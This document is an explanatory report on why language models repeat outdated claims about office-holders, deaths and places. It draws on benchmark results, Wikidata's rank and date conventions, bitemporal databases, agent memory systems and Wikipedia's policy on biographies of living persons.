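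The year implied by a model's choice of tense is also hard to change. The researchers stated a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They tried 351 years on a small OLMo 2 model trained to use such prompts. When asked for the current year, the model gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the 12 models compared. It always repeated the year correctly, but its tense matched for only 53% of the years. An assistant may therefore give the correct year when asked and still write as if it were an earlier one.

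### Newer models have the same habit

All of these models are small, and most are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest replication on newer models concerns provinces rather than people. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, which gave thousands of places a new province that day. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

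They first identified 20 models that had learned about the reform, counting a model if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. They then asked these models which province a ward belongs to, giving its old address and no date. Fourteen of the 20, including GPT-6, gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%. Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and added that it had changed, which is more helpful than giving the old name alone.

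Using an old address in a question arguably prompts the model to give an old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names. For names that had also existed before the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82%. "Who is the mayor of Dunmere?" contains no outdated address, so the strongest models may do better on office-holders than the first test suggests. But Phan and Nguyen did not test office-holders, and a small town's new mayor gets far less coverage than a national reform.

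Putting today's date at the start of the question worked much better than putting it in the system prompt. When the date was in the system prompt and reasoning (the working that a model writes before its answer) was off, ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the question started with "as of" and the date, and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Offering models a tool that returns the date was not enough, because five of the six tested without reasoning never used it.

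Reasoning alone did not solve the problem either. On undated questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province in 51% of its answers without reasoning and 9% with it. With reasoning, many of its answers named both provinces, with the old one first.

A date can also lead a model to report a change that never happened. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards from unchanged provinces in neighbouring ones, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. The same error with office-holders would be naming a successor to a mayor who is still in office.

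### What an assistant should do instead

Instructing an assistant to say when it is unsure would still leave many outdated names unflagged. In the earlier estimate for 100 offices, about 25 of the stored names were out of date 14 months after the cutoff. A confidence filter that lets through 55% of stale answers, the average that Elbadry and colleagues measured, would pass about 14 of those names without a warning. The best current models may estimate their confidence more accurately than the small models in that study, but, as in the Maduro case, training text from before a handover contains no evidence against the old name.

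Searching whenever an answer contains a status claim avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A system can also add today's date to the question before the model answers, but an automatic rewrite can add false assumptions. When Phan and Nguyen had DeepSeek rewrite questions for six other models, all six gave fewer bare old answers. But DeepSeek inserted the old province as a fact into 7 of 80 questions, and accuracy on unchanged places fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. A rewrite of a question about Tarrick should therefore avoid calling him "Mayor Tarrick" unless the user did.

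If the assistant can't search, an as-of date still helps, but using the training cutoff as that date is risky. "As of September 2022, Thomas Tuchel was the coach of Paris Saint-Germain" would have been false, because he had already left. It is safer to state when the status began, if the model knows it, and to state separately when the model's information ends. "Owen Tarrick became mayor of Dunmere in 2019, and my information ends in January 2026" is true whether he left before the cutoff, left after it or is still in office.

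## How Wikidata records offices and deaths, and whether models use the dates

The sentence "Owen Tarrick was mayor from 2019 to March 2026" never goes out of date, but a model can only write it if some source gives both dates. Most text about a mayor gives neither. Wikidata, the public database from which Hossain and colleagues took their handovers, has fields for the start and end dates. The volunteers who maintain it follow rules that distinguish claims that have expired from claims that were never true.

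### From a triple to a dated statement

Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Its smallest unit is the triple, made up of a subject, a predicate and an object. Wikidata's *Data model* gives the example "Tim Berners-Lee, employer, CERN". For the invented mayor, the triple would be "Dunmere, head of government, Owen Tarrick". Every person or place has its own page, called an item, with its own number. The mayor and the accountant would have different numbers, which keeps their facts separate as long as editors and software pick the right number.

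A bare triple has no date, so Wikidata lets editors attach qualifiers, which are further pairs of a property and a value. *Data model* classes the qualifiers start time and end time as restrictive, meaning they change what the statement claims and anyone using the data has to take them into account. A statement can also have references to its sources, and it always has a rank. A complete statement might be: Dunmere, head of government, Owen Tarrick; start time, 2019; end time, 2 March 2026; reference, the council's notice of his resignation; rank, normal.

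Wikidata records claims from sources without trying to settle whether they are true, so the references matter. Wikidata's *Help:Statements* explains that it gives the population of Germany only according to a particular source, such as *The World Factbook*. Similarly, teaching slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, explain that Wikidata records that the writer Douglas Adams lived in London before a certain date, according to Wikipedia. Adams died in 2001, so a model that drops the source and the date is left with the false claim that he lives in London.

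Wikidata ranks each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Under *Help:Ranking*, every statement starts as normal, which implies no judgement about whether it is accurate or current. Editors give the preferred rank to the most current or best-supported value, such as the present mayor in a city's list of mayors. Former posts, such as Hillary Clinton's as senator and secretary of state, keep the normal rank. The deprecated rank marks a value as wrong.

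An ordinary query selects values by rank and ignores the dates. It returns the preferred values if there are any and the normal ones otherwise, but never the deprecated ones. Suppose Ada Renshaw succeeds Tarrick as mayor, and an editor adds her name and his end date but leaves him with the preferred rank. A query for the mayor still returns only Tarrick. If no mayor has the preferred rank, the query returns every mayor on record. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value*, which uses the mayor of Berlin as an example, describes a missing preferred rank as the most likely fault.

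A query that starts from the person can mislead even when every editor has followed the rules. If mayor of Dunmere is the only post Tarrick ever holds, it will be the only position listed on his page, and a query for his position will return it for the rest of his life, even after he leaves office.

The dates are also missing from Wikidata's simplified "truthy" export, though the full export keeps them. According to *RDF binding*, part of the documentation for Wikidata's software, Wikibase, the truthy file omits deprecated statements, and normal-rank statements where a preferred one exists. Wikibase's *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder* adds that it leaves out ranks, qualifiers and references. For Tarrick's career, the file contains only "Owen Tarrick, position held, mayor of Dunmere". A developer who trained a model on this file would be giving it facts that may be out of date, without the dates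 that show when they were true.

### Expired values and false ones

When someone divorces, retires or loses an election, Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation* tells editors to keep the old value, which was true for a time, and add an end time rather than deprecate it. Deprecation is for values once thought correct and now known to be wrong, and editors should give a reason for it. The listed reasons include "incorrect value", "election result invalidated" and, for a date of death, "person found to be alive". Another is "conflation", Wikidata's term for an identity mix-up. The example in the *Glossary* is a page that combines one person's date of birth with a namesake's occupation.

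The word "outdated" can confuse readers because Wikidata's help pages use it in two senses. *Help:Deprecation* uses "outdated" for values that have expired, while *Help:Ranking* uses "outdated knowledge" for claims that were never correct, such as that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. The guidance on how to treat each kind is the same on both pages.

Editors keep false values mainly so that nobody adds them again. Most sources date the novelist Honoré de Balzac's death to 18 August 1850, but the German National Library's usually reliable catalogue gives 19 August. Wikidata includes the second date but marks it as deprecated, with the reason "incorrect value". An editor who finds that date in the catalogue can then see that someone has already considered it. A trivia website gives 17 August, which Wikidata's editors leave out because they don't consider the site reliable.

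Developers of systems that store facts for a language model face the same choice. If a developer deletes a false claim about Tarrick, the system has no record that the claim is false when a search finds the original article again. Storing a note that the claim is false, with the reason, would help. But the database would then hold a false accusation next to his name, and software that ignores the rank could repeat it.

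Wikidata limits this risk by requiring a public source even for deprecated statements, which its policy on living people also covers. Editors would have to delete an invented bribery charge that appears in no publication.

### What a missing death date means

Wikidata has two special entries for a property without an ordinary value. "No value" is a positive claim that none exists, and *Help:Statements* recommends it for recording that Elizabeth I of England had no children. "Unknown value" means that a value exists but the database doesn't have it, as with Shakespeare's date of birth. The information may be lost, or the person who made the entry may not have known it.

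For a date of death, "unknown value" means that the person has died but the database lacks the date. "No value" would mean that the person hasn't died, which is a status claim and can become outdated like any other. Editors do confuse the two, and the mistake could record a dead person as living. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track faults and requests, a contributor suggested an automatic check that could catch such confusions, pointing out that everyone has a date of birth, even if nobody knows it.

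Often there is no entry, which isn't evidence either way. *Glossary* says that the presence of one statement doesn't imply that similar ones are present, and that the software has no indicator of completeness. A footballer born in 1890 may have no date of death on Wikidata because nobody has added it. Wikipedia's presumption of life is a rule for editors and doesn't make a blank field evidence that someone is alive.

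A missing end date is equally poor evidence that someone still holds an office. *IA-RAG* (2026), a retrieval system for questions about time, instructs the model to look for an explicit end to a term and otherwise to "assume the holder remains in position". That is reasonable if someone checked the record last week. If the last check was 14 months ago and holders serve four years on average, the earlier estimate gives a 25% chance that the holder has left. It would be safer to name the holder with the date of the latest evidence.

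### Valid time and record time

Valid time is when a fact is true in the world, and record time is when a database holds it as true. A bitemporal database stores both. Database researchers call record time "transaction time". *ClinicalBench* (2026), a study of questions about medical records, traces that term to the work of Snodgrass.

Suppose that Tarrick resigned on 2 March 2026, that Renshaw took over the same day, and that an editor updated the record on 5 March. A bitemporal database would then hold three rows:

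| Mayor | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrick | 2019 | No end date | 2019 | 5 March 2026 |
| Tarrick | 2019 | 2 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | Still held |
| Renshaw | 2 March 2026 | No end date | 5 March 2026 | Still held |

A full query needs two dates, t for the moment in the world and s for the state of the database. It returns each row for which

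valid from ≤ t < valid until

recorded from ≤ s < recorded until

A model without search is like a database with s stuck at its training cutoff, which for the model in this example is January 2026. The queries then return the following:

| Question | Asked on | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was mayor in January 2022? | 10 June 2026 | Database or model | Tarrick (correct) |
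| Who is the mayor? | 3 March 2026 | Database | Tarrick (a day out of date) |
| Who is the mayor? | 10 June 2026 | Database | Renshaw (correct) |
| Who is the mayor? | 10 June 2026 | Model without search | Tarrick (three months out of date) |
| Who was mayor on 3 March? | 10 June 2026 | Database | Renshaw (correct) |
| Whom did the database name as mayor on 3 March? | 10 June 2026 | Database history | Tarrick (correct) |

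The last two questions have different answers. If Renshaw complains that an assistant got her job wrong on 3 March, the history shows that the database was out of date and the assistant repeated its entry accurately, so the database needs faster updates. If the assistant makes the same mistake on 10 June, it either didn't consult the database or didn't use what it found, so the assistant needs to be changed.

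Wikidata keeps valid time in its qualifiers and record time in each page's revision history. The item data also includes a "modified" date, described in Wikibase's *JSON*, but this covers the whole item. Correcting Dunmere's population updates that date even if nobody has checked who the mayor is. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) distinguishes when someone last verified a piece of evidence from when someone wrote it. Ideally, an assistant would have the verification date for each status claim, and a page's "modified" date is a poor substitute.

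### A false death report

A false report of a death has a record time but no valid time. Suppose that the father of Tarrick, the former mayor, dies on 3 May 2026, and a news site confuses the two men and reports that Tarrick has died. On 4 May, an editor adds 3 May to Tarrick's page as his date of death. The site withdraws its story on 6 May, and the next day an editor deprecates the date with the reason "person found to be alive".

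| Query | Result on 5 May | Result on 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query for Tarrick's date of death | 3 May 2026 | Nothing |
| Query for every statement, with ranks and reasons | 3 May 2026, normal rank | 3 May 2026, deprecated, "person found to be alive" |
| Ordinary query for former mayors with no date of death | Omits Tarrick | Includes Tarrick |
| Query for every statement, if the editor deletes the date instead | 3 May 2026, normal rank | Nothing |
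| Copy of the database downloaded on 5 May | 3 May 2026 | 3 May 2026 |

An end time can't correct a claim that was never true. If the editor had added an end time of 7 May instead of deprecating the date, the record would have shown Tarrick as dead for four days.

On 10 June the ordinary query returns the same blank for Tarrick as for someone whose page nobody has checked, although an editor has looked into his case and found him alive. When a user asks whether Tarrick has died, an assistant should therefore run the fuller query. It can then reply that a news site reported his death in May and withdrew the story. A user who only wants to know when he was mayor doesn't need to hear about the withdrawn report.

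The downloaded copy is the hardest to fix because an editor's correction doesn't reach files that people have already saved, or a model already trained on them.

### Whether models use the dates

Dated records only help if models take account of the dates, and experiments with outdated documents by Ahmed and colleagues offer evidence on whether they do. Of their 317 reversals, 100 were in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under a doctrine called *Chevron*. For each reversal, the researchers recorded the old and current answers and prepared a short document supporting each, based on an official source.

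In the most neutral version of the test, the outdated document was labeled only with a heading that gave the year, and nothing told the model to trust it. Llama-3.1-8B stopped answering correctly on 16 of the 53 medical questions it had got right without the document (30%), and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 19 of 51 (37%). In the other subjects, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the medical rates to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Many real systems probably contain such an instruction, because developers want answers to be based on the retrieved pages.

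The models followed up-to-date documents just as readily. When the document was current, six open models told to follow it each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models could therefore use a document but were poor at judging whether it still applied.

To isolate the effect of dates, the next experiment used 50 reversals with a clear end date. The researchers showed a model the same document twice and changed only the date for which it had to answer. The old guidance still applied on the first date but had lapsed by the second, so the model should have switched answers. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the end date was stated explicitly, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. The small versions of both models improved much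 less. Even with the end date stated, they gave the old answer only 18 to 42 percentage points less often after that date than before it.

Wikidata's end time supplies the information missing from the 2024 council page about Tarrick. A system that retrieves both could add a line above the page, such as "Tarrick's term ended on 2 March 2026", and a large model would then probably answer correctly.

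This extrapolates from rules and guidance to people, but the internals of the two large models give it some support. The components that helped them apply an end date also contributed when they compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. This suggests a general ability to compare that doesn't seem specific to medicine or law.

Asking a model whether a document is out of date works less well. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told in a separate prompt to follow the outdated document, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong.

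Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Their program scored each search result on its relevance and date, with a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement. This lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but the benefit nearly vanished without dates. When the dates were wrong, the program never chose the current document and did worse than a search that ignored dates. Web pages often display a new date after a trivial edit, so a system that favours recent pages could easily promote an old claim about a mayor.

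A model may misread a period even when both its start and end are stated. Merimi and colleagues had models reconsider decisions after later news, such as whether to keep a restaurant booking after notice of a power cut. When the disruption ended before the planned activity, and so didn't matter, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B still abandoned every decision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them all. When the disruption began only after the activity, Qwen3-8B abandoned 94% of the decisions. A model with this weakness might read that Renshaw will take office in May and call her the mayor in April. Ordinary software can compare the dates first and give the model only the statement that applies.

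### Memories that keep old facts

Developers have begun to build dated records into AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many sessions. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe a memory service that turns conversations and other data into a knowledge graph. Each fact has four timestamps, which record when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the entry and when the system retired it (*ElephantBroker*, 2026). When a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep marks the old one as no longer valid instead of overwriting it (*Graph-based Agent Memory*, 2026). After a user moves house, for example, the system can still answer "where did the user live in February?" (*Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, 2026).

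This is better than a memory that only stamps each note with the time of writing. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that such a stamp dates the note and doesn't show how long the fact in it holds. A model that reads "Tarrick is the mayor, noted 12 February 2026" in June can't tell from the note whether Tarrick is still the mayor.

The weak point is extraction, in which a language model usually has to read a message, pick out the fact and work out when it began or ended. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* notes that in another family of graph memories, many errors now come from extraction rather than search. The end of a status is especially easy to miss because people seldom state it directly. A message that mentions "Mayor Renshaw's budget" implies, without naming Tarrick, that he has left office. *STALE* (2026) reports that earlier memory tests rarely isolated such changes, and it tests whether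 agents notice them.

A memory system can also store the right dates but fail to use them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories, so an expired fact could still come up first because its wording matches the question. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several newer systems that address parts of the problem. One of them, A-TMA, labels memories as current, historical or transitional. Its developers measure errors separately in maintaining the memory, retrieving from it and answering, which helps to find out why an agent called Tarrick the mayor.

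These systems mostly store what users have told them, and the tests cover past conversations, so the results offer little evidence on claims about public figures. A memory that handles every contradiction by ending a fact's period of validity would treat the false death report as the careless editor did, and record that Tarrick was dead for four days. Zep's four timestamps can represent a claim that was never true, but something has to determine that the report was false rather than out of date.

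### Where the records fall short

Dated records depend on someone updating them. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a Wikidata contributor mentions having just added the "new(ish)" mayor of Washington, D.C., marked her as preferred and reset the old mayor's rank. This took three manual edits, for a city that is closely watched. A similar update for Dunmere might take months to be made. Even a prompt edit can take time to reach the query service, a delay that *Glossary* calls lag.

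Editors also make mistakes with ranks. In another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, an experienced editor complains that most new users don't notice ranks. They add values with the wrong rank or delete values they should deprecate, and people then ask why Wikipedia shows the wrong statement. A system that reads Wikidata can guard against this by checking end dates instead of relying on rank.

Vandalism is harder to detect. When a vandal adds a false date of death, the statement gets the normal rank, and an ordinary query returns it like any other. Requiring a reference excludes false dates added without one, but some references record only that a value came from Wikipedia, which isn't independent confirmation. Before telling anyone that a person has died, an assistant should open the source and check that it reports that person's death.

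Some offices have more than one claimant. Ranks are supposed to reflect the consensus of Wikidata's editors, who can add a "statement disputed by" qualifier to show who disagrees. An ordinary query for the value omits that qualifier and returns either the name with the better rank or both names with no explanation. An assistant should report the dispute and who recognizes each claimant.

If a court had annulled Tarrick's election in 2021, editors could deprecate the result using the listed reason "election result invalidated". But he would have run the town for two years, and an end date would describe that better. The safest answer would say that he ran the town for two years and that a court annulled his election.

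Wikidata's coverage is thinnest for the people models already have the least information about. A small-town mayor may have no Wikidata item, or one that gives only a start date. The council's website is then probably a better source. If that doesn't settle the question either, the assistant should give the date of the last evidence it found and say that it couldn't confirm who holds the office now.

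## Wikipedia's policy on living persons

Dates show when a claim about someone was true, but a false accusation can also include dates. Wikipedia's editors have separate rules for deciding whether to include a claim about a living person. Some of the cases behind those rules, including an invented crime and two premature reports of death, look much like the errors that language models now make.

### From a hoax to a policy

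On 26 May 2005 an anonymous editor created a Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The editor wrote that Seigenthaler had once been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy and had later moved to the Soviet Union. Neither claim was true. Three days later another editor corrected the spelling of "early" but left the accusation in place. The accusation stayed up for almost four months, until a friend told Seigenthaler about it. Websites that republished Wikipedia's articles displayed it for several weeks longer.

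Wikipedia's policy on living persons began as a page created in December 2005. *News and notes* (2006), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, links the page's creation to a dispute with an activist who had objected to the article about himself. Editors relied on the page increasingly after the Seigenthaler affair and upgraded it from a guideline to a policy in July 2006.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had stated the principle behind it that May, in a message titled "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Three days later he added that editors should delete any unsourced statement that would be libellous if false and ask about it on the article's discussion page, instead of marking it "citation needed". A "citation needed" tag warns readers but leaves the accusation in the article. The Seigenthaler article had included a warning, "Nothing was ever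 proven", which if anything made the story sound more plausible.

In January 2009, Senator Edward Kennedy had a seizure at Barack Obama's inaugural lunch, and early press reports wrongly said that Senator Robert Byrd had also fallen ill. Anonymous editors then changed both men's Wikipedia articles to say they had died. The Signpost's *In the news* (2009) reports that Kennedy's article said he "was removed in a wheelchair, and died shortly after". Other editors reversed the changes to Kennedy's article within five minutes and to Byrd's within four, according to The Signpost's *Flagged Revisions* (2009).

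Wales wanted to use Flagged Revisions, software that hides a new edit from readers until an experienced editor approves it. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian quoted him as saying the software would have "100% prevented" the false reports. In a poll that month, 429 editors supported a limited trial and 281 opposed it. The English Wikipedia tried a version in 2010 and adopted it after another discussion in 2012, but by 2021 editors were not using it widely on biographies of living people.

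Four or five minutes is fast, but many people were watching those two articles that day. An August 2006 headline in The Signpost reported that false information about deaths had remained in baseball players' biographies for a month.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, addressed this difference in attention in *Biographies of living people* (2009), a resolution that binds all its projects. Its board noted that Wikipedia's articles often appear among the top search results, so an employer or neighbour who looks someone up may well read one. It also warned that articles about people who are "only marginally well-known" are often neglected and improve slowly, if at all. The board asked every language edition to have a policy on living people, and the Foundation said the board was unanimous. The resolution also called for respect for privacy, better ways to check edits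 and report problems, and patience with people who complain about how an article describes them.

### What an editor does with an accusation

Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, as worded in May 2024, editors should immediately delete any contentious claim about a living person that has no source or a poor one, without discussing it first. This applies whether the claim is damaging, flattering or neutral. For example, if someone adds to the article on Dunmere that Owen Tarrick resigned because police had charged him with bribery, and cites a blog, any editor who sees the claim should delete it. The policy applies to every page on the site, so nobody may repeat the charge on the article's discussion page either.

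If the first editor restores the claim, the second can delete it again. Wikipedia normally limits how often one person may reverse other people's edits to a page, but it exempts these deletions. Whoever adds or restores the material has the burden of proof, and restoring it without significant changes requires other editors' agreement. Administrators can lock the page or block people who keep breaking the rules.

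The editor who wants to include the claim then has to find a better source. Blogs and social media posts by anyone other than the subject never count. Tabloid stories aren't enough by themselves, on the reasoning that a claim worth including will also have appeared somewhere more reliable. Editors also have to watch for circular reporting, in which a news outlet copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the outlet as proof.

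Suppose the search turns up a 2021 judgment convicting an Owen Tarrick of fraud. The policy forbids using court records and other public documents to support a claim about a living person. Once a reliable secondary source, such as a newspaper, has discussed a record, editors may use the record to add to that source's account. This helps prevent identity mix-ups. The judgment concerns the accountant, but an editor who has only the name could easily attach it to the mayor. A newspaper report of the trial would probably mention the defendant's job and home town.

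An editor proposed relaxing this ban in July 2024, on Wikipedia's talk page for biographies of living persons. The editor argued that some courts publish case documents online, and that once a court has done so, "as to privacy, the horse has bolted". That is a reasonable answer to the privacy concern, but a published judgment can still be about a different person named Owen Tarrick.

Suppose several national newspapers report that police are investigating Tarrick, the former mayor. If he counts as a public figure, the allegation belongs in the article, even if he dislikes it, as long as it is noteworthy, relevant and documented by multiple reliable independent sources. The article should say only that he faces the allegation, and it should include any denial. If he isn't a public figure, editors must "seriously consider not including" anything that suggests he committed a crime unless a court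 has convicted him, though the policy doesn't ban them from including it.

The same caution applies to single words. As *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* explains, Wikipedia's article titles call a death a "killing" until a court convicts someone of murder. In early 2026 the article on Luigi Mangione introduced him as "accused of killing" Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. It used "murder" and its variants 51 times, always as an allegation. Editors renamed the article on Charlie Kirk's death from "Shooting of" to "Killing of" and then, after a discussion with 584 comments, to "Assassination of". They accepted "assassination" because high-quality news sources increasingly used the word and, unlike "murder", it doesn't depend on a verdict. A model that shortens "charged with murder" to "murderer" presents an accusation as a proven fact.

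Court decisions can also appear to conflict. The policy gives the example of O. J. Simpson. A criminal jury acquitted him of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury later held him liable for the same deaths. Neither decision overruled the other, so an article has to explain both.

### Who counts as living

The policy covers anyone born within the past 115 years, whom editors presume to be alive unless a reliable source has confirmed the death. Editors presume that anyone older is dead unless reliable sources confirm that the person was living within the past two years.

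The exception for the very old applies to at least one person. As of July 2026, GRG's *World Supercentenarian Rankings List*, from a group that validates extreme ages, listed Ethel Caterham of the United Kingdom, born on 21 August 1909, as the oldest living person. Caterham passed Wikipedia's age limit in August 2024, so the policy now covers her only because of recent evidence that she is alive. A confirmation from July 2026 counts until July 2028. If nobody published anything about her in between, editors would then start to presume that she was dead, even without a report of her death.

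An older wording of the rule referred editors to Wikipedia's own article on the oldest people. Bulten, a Wikipedia editor, objected on the page *BDP* that the people maintaining such articles had no agreed, objective standard for whom to include. The 2024 wording calls for reliable sources instead.

| What editors know | How they treat the person | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Born within the past 115 years, no confirmed death | Living | An actor born in 1940 who has not been in the news since 2010 |
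| Born over 115 years ago, no evidence of life in the past two years | Dead | A footballer born in 1890 whose death nobody has recorded |
| Born over 115 years ago, confirmed alive in the past two years | Living | Ethel Caterham, on the evidence from July 2026 |
| Reliable source confirms a recent death | Dead, but the policy can still cover sensitive claims for up to two years | Charlie Kirk, until September 2027 at the latest |
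| Declared dead in absentia | Outside the policy | A missing sailor whom a court has declared dead without a body |
| Date of birth unknown | Judged from dated events in the person's life | Someone who married in 1920, almost certainly born over 115 years ago |

The policy can extend to people who have recently died, but not automatically. The extension can last six months, a year or, "at the outside", two years, and it mainly protects relatives and friends from contentious claims, such as those about a possible suicide or a gruesome crime. A model that invents details of how someone died can hurt the family even when the death itself is certain.

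The presumption of life is meant to avoid the more harmful mistake, and it can be a poor guide to whether someone is alive. In the American life table used earlier, 46% of 85-year-old men die within five years. If a man was last reported alive five years ago, at 85, the chance that he has since died is nearly even, yet editors still treat him as living. This makes sense because a careless biography of a living man can get him fired, while unnecessary care does little harm if he is dead.

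A model that adopts the presumption should use it to decide how carefully to write, not whether to call the man alive. It can write "I found no report of his death, and the latest report of him dates from 2021", which is accurate whether he is alive or dead. For the missing sailor, "a court declared him dead in 2019" is better than "he died in 2019" because it remains true even if he later turns up alive.

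### Objections from editors

An early version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons included "do no harm" as a rule of thumb. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors later rejected it as a principle because it conflicted with neutrality. Wikipedia defines neutrality as fairly representing all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Reporting a minister's corruption conviction harms the minister, but leaving it out of a biography would mislead readers. The policy therefore tells editors to consider possible harm but doesn't treat it as a sufficient reason to remove a fact.

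The essay proposes a three-question test. Have mainstream sources covered the information over an extended period? Is it definite and factual rather than speculative? Would it take up a fair share of the article, given what the person is known for? If all the answers are yes, including the information is reasonable, and if all are no, editors should remove it. The test doesn't cover mixed answers, which editors probably argue about most.

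Many of those arguments are about whether someone is a public figure. Wikipedia's page on topics to avoid, an essay in circulation in August 2026, describes how they can become impossible to resolve. The neutrality rules favour including a widely reported allegation if the person is high-profile, while the rules on living people favour leaving it out if the person is low-profile. Editors who disagree about a person's profile, as they might with the mayor of a small town, can each believe that policy supports them, and no version of the article can satisfy both.

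The biographies of living persons policy could also give people too much control over their own biographies. Editors should be lenient when people delete errors or unsourced claims about themselves, but the policy warns against removing appropriate material "simply because the subject objects to it", which would bias the article in that person's favour. Politicians and executives have more time and help to pursue complaints than most people do, so giving in to persistent complaints would mainly protect the powerful. A developer that removes claims on request faces the same risk.

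Some editors would go much further. Wikipedia's essay on the BLP ("biographies of living persons") problem records a minority view that Wikipedia should not write about living people at all, or should cover only those who are indisputably notable, such as Joe Biden. In 2008 another group proposed deleting any living person's biography whenever a deletion debate ended without agreement to keep it. The Signpost (2008) counted over 300 comments within 48 hours, about 70% of them in favour. The 2024 policy contains a narrower rule, under which an administrator may delete an article if its subject is relatively unknown and has asked for deletion, and editors can't agree.

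### Evidence on whether the policy works

Most of the evidence concerns citations, which are easier to count than false claims. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) found that biographies, about 30% of Wikipedia's articles, generally have plenty of references. But they were also among the subjects with the highest "reference risk", meaning that they relied more than most on unreliable sources. Editors seem to follow the instruction to cite sources more consistently than the instruction to choose reliable ones. The comparison with other subjects is partly unfair to them, since articles on subjects like physics can draw on scientific journals, which rarely cover television actors.

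*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that the number of uncited sentences on the English Wikipedia has fallen steadily over ten years. It also cites a finding that once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time it remains in an article falls to a third. Both findings cover all subjects, so they can't show what the policy on living people contributed to better sourcing.

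*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Political biographies led the 50 Wikipedia articles with the most citations, while Grokipedia's top 50 were almost all about places, with Elon Musk the main exception. The study suggests the policy on living persons as one possible reason for Wikipedia's pattern but can't confirm it. This explanation looks doubtful for the biographies the study names, because Lenin, Stalin, Mandela and Gaddafi are all dead, and Lenin died 81 years before the policy existed. Fame and the volume of scholarship may explain their citations just as well.

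Editors also enforce the policy through deletion debates. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites earlier research showing that editors can use these debates to deal with controversial biographies of living people. Deleted articles leave no citations to count, so studies of surviving articles miss part of the policy's effect.

None of these measurements shows how many claims about living people are false, or how many would be false without the policy. A better test would be to check a random sample of claims from biographies of living and recently dead people against independent sources, and record how long each error had lasted. The board's warning about neglected articles suggests sampling little-known people separately, because an average across all biographies could hide the difference between a month-long error about a baseball player and a four-minute error about a senator.

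### Rules that a model could adopt

Wikipedia's editors work on one public article per person, with named sources, a record of every change and a noticeboard for disputes. A language model writes a new text for each user, usually in private and, by default, without any of these features. Some of Wikipedia's rules still work for models because they concern what a sentence claims and what supports it.

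Wales's advice against "citation needed" applies almost directly to language models, whose equivalent of the tag is a hedge, such as "some reports suggest that Tarrick faced bribery charges, though I can't confirm this". If the model has no such reports, "some reports suggest" is itself an invented claim, and the user still comes away with the idea of a bribe. The model should leave out any accusation it has no support for and answer the rest of the question.

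The burden of proof also applies to language models, although no separate person adds the claim. Every answer can count as a new edit, so a model would need support each time it makes an accusation, even one it has made before. Frequent repetition in the training data isn't enough support, because a model can't trace the repetition to its sources or tell whether a hundred pages copied one another. A citation can also be wrong, as when Grok misattributed a rumour about Kirk's killing, so something has to open the cited page and check that it supports the claim.

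Wikipedia editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. This is probably the hardest rule for a model to follow, since combining sources is much of what people use models for. A narrower version would still prevent many identity mix-ups. The model could summarize several pages about Tarrick, but it would need a source that explicitly connects the mayor to the fraud conviction before including both in one biography.

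If reliable sources disagree about a person's date of birth, the Wikipedia article must give all the dates and note the discrepancy. Editors may not pick the one they consider "most likely". Without instructions, a language model will tend to give only the most likely date, though giving each date with its source takes just a few extra words.

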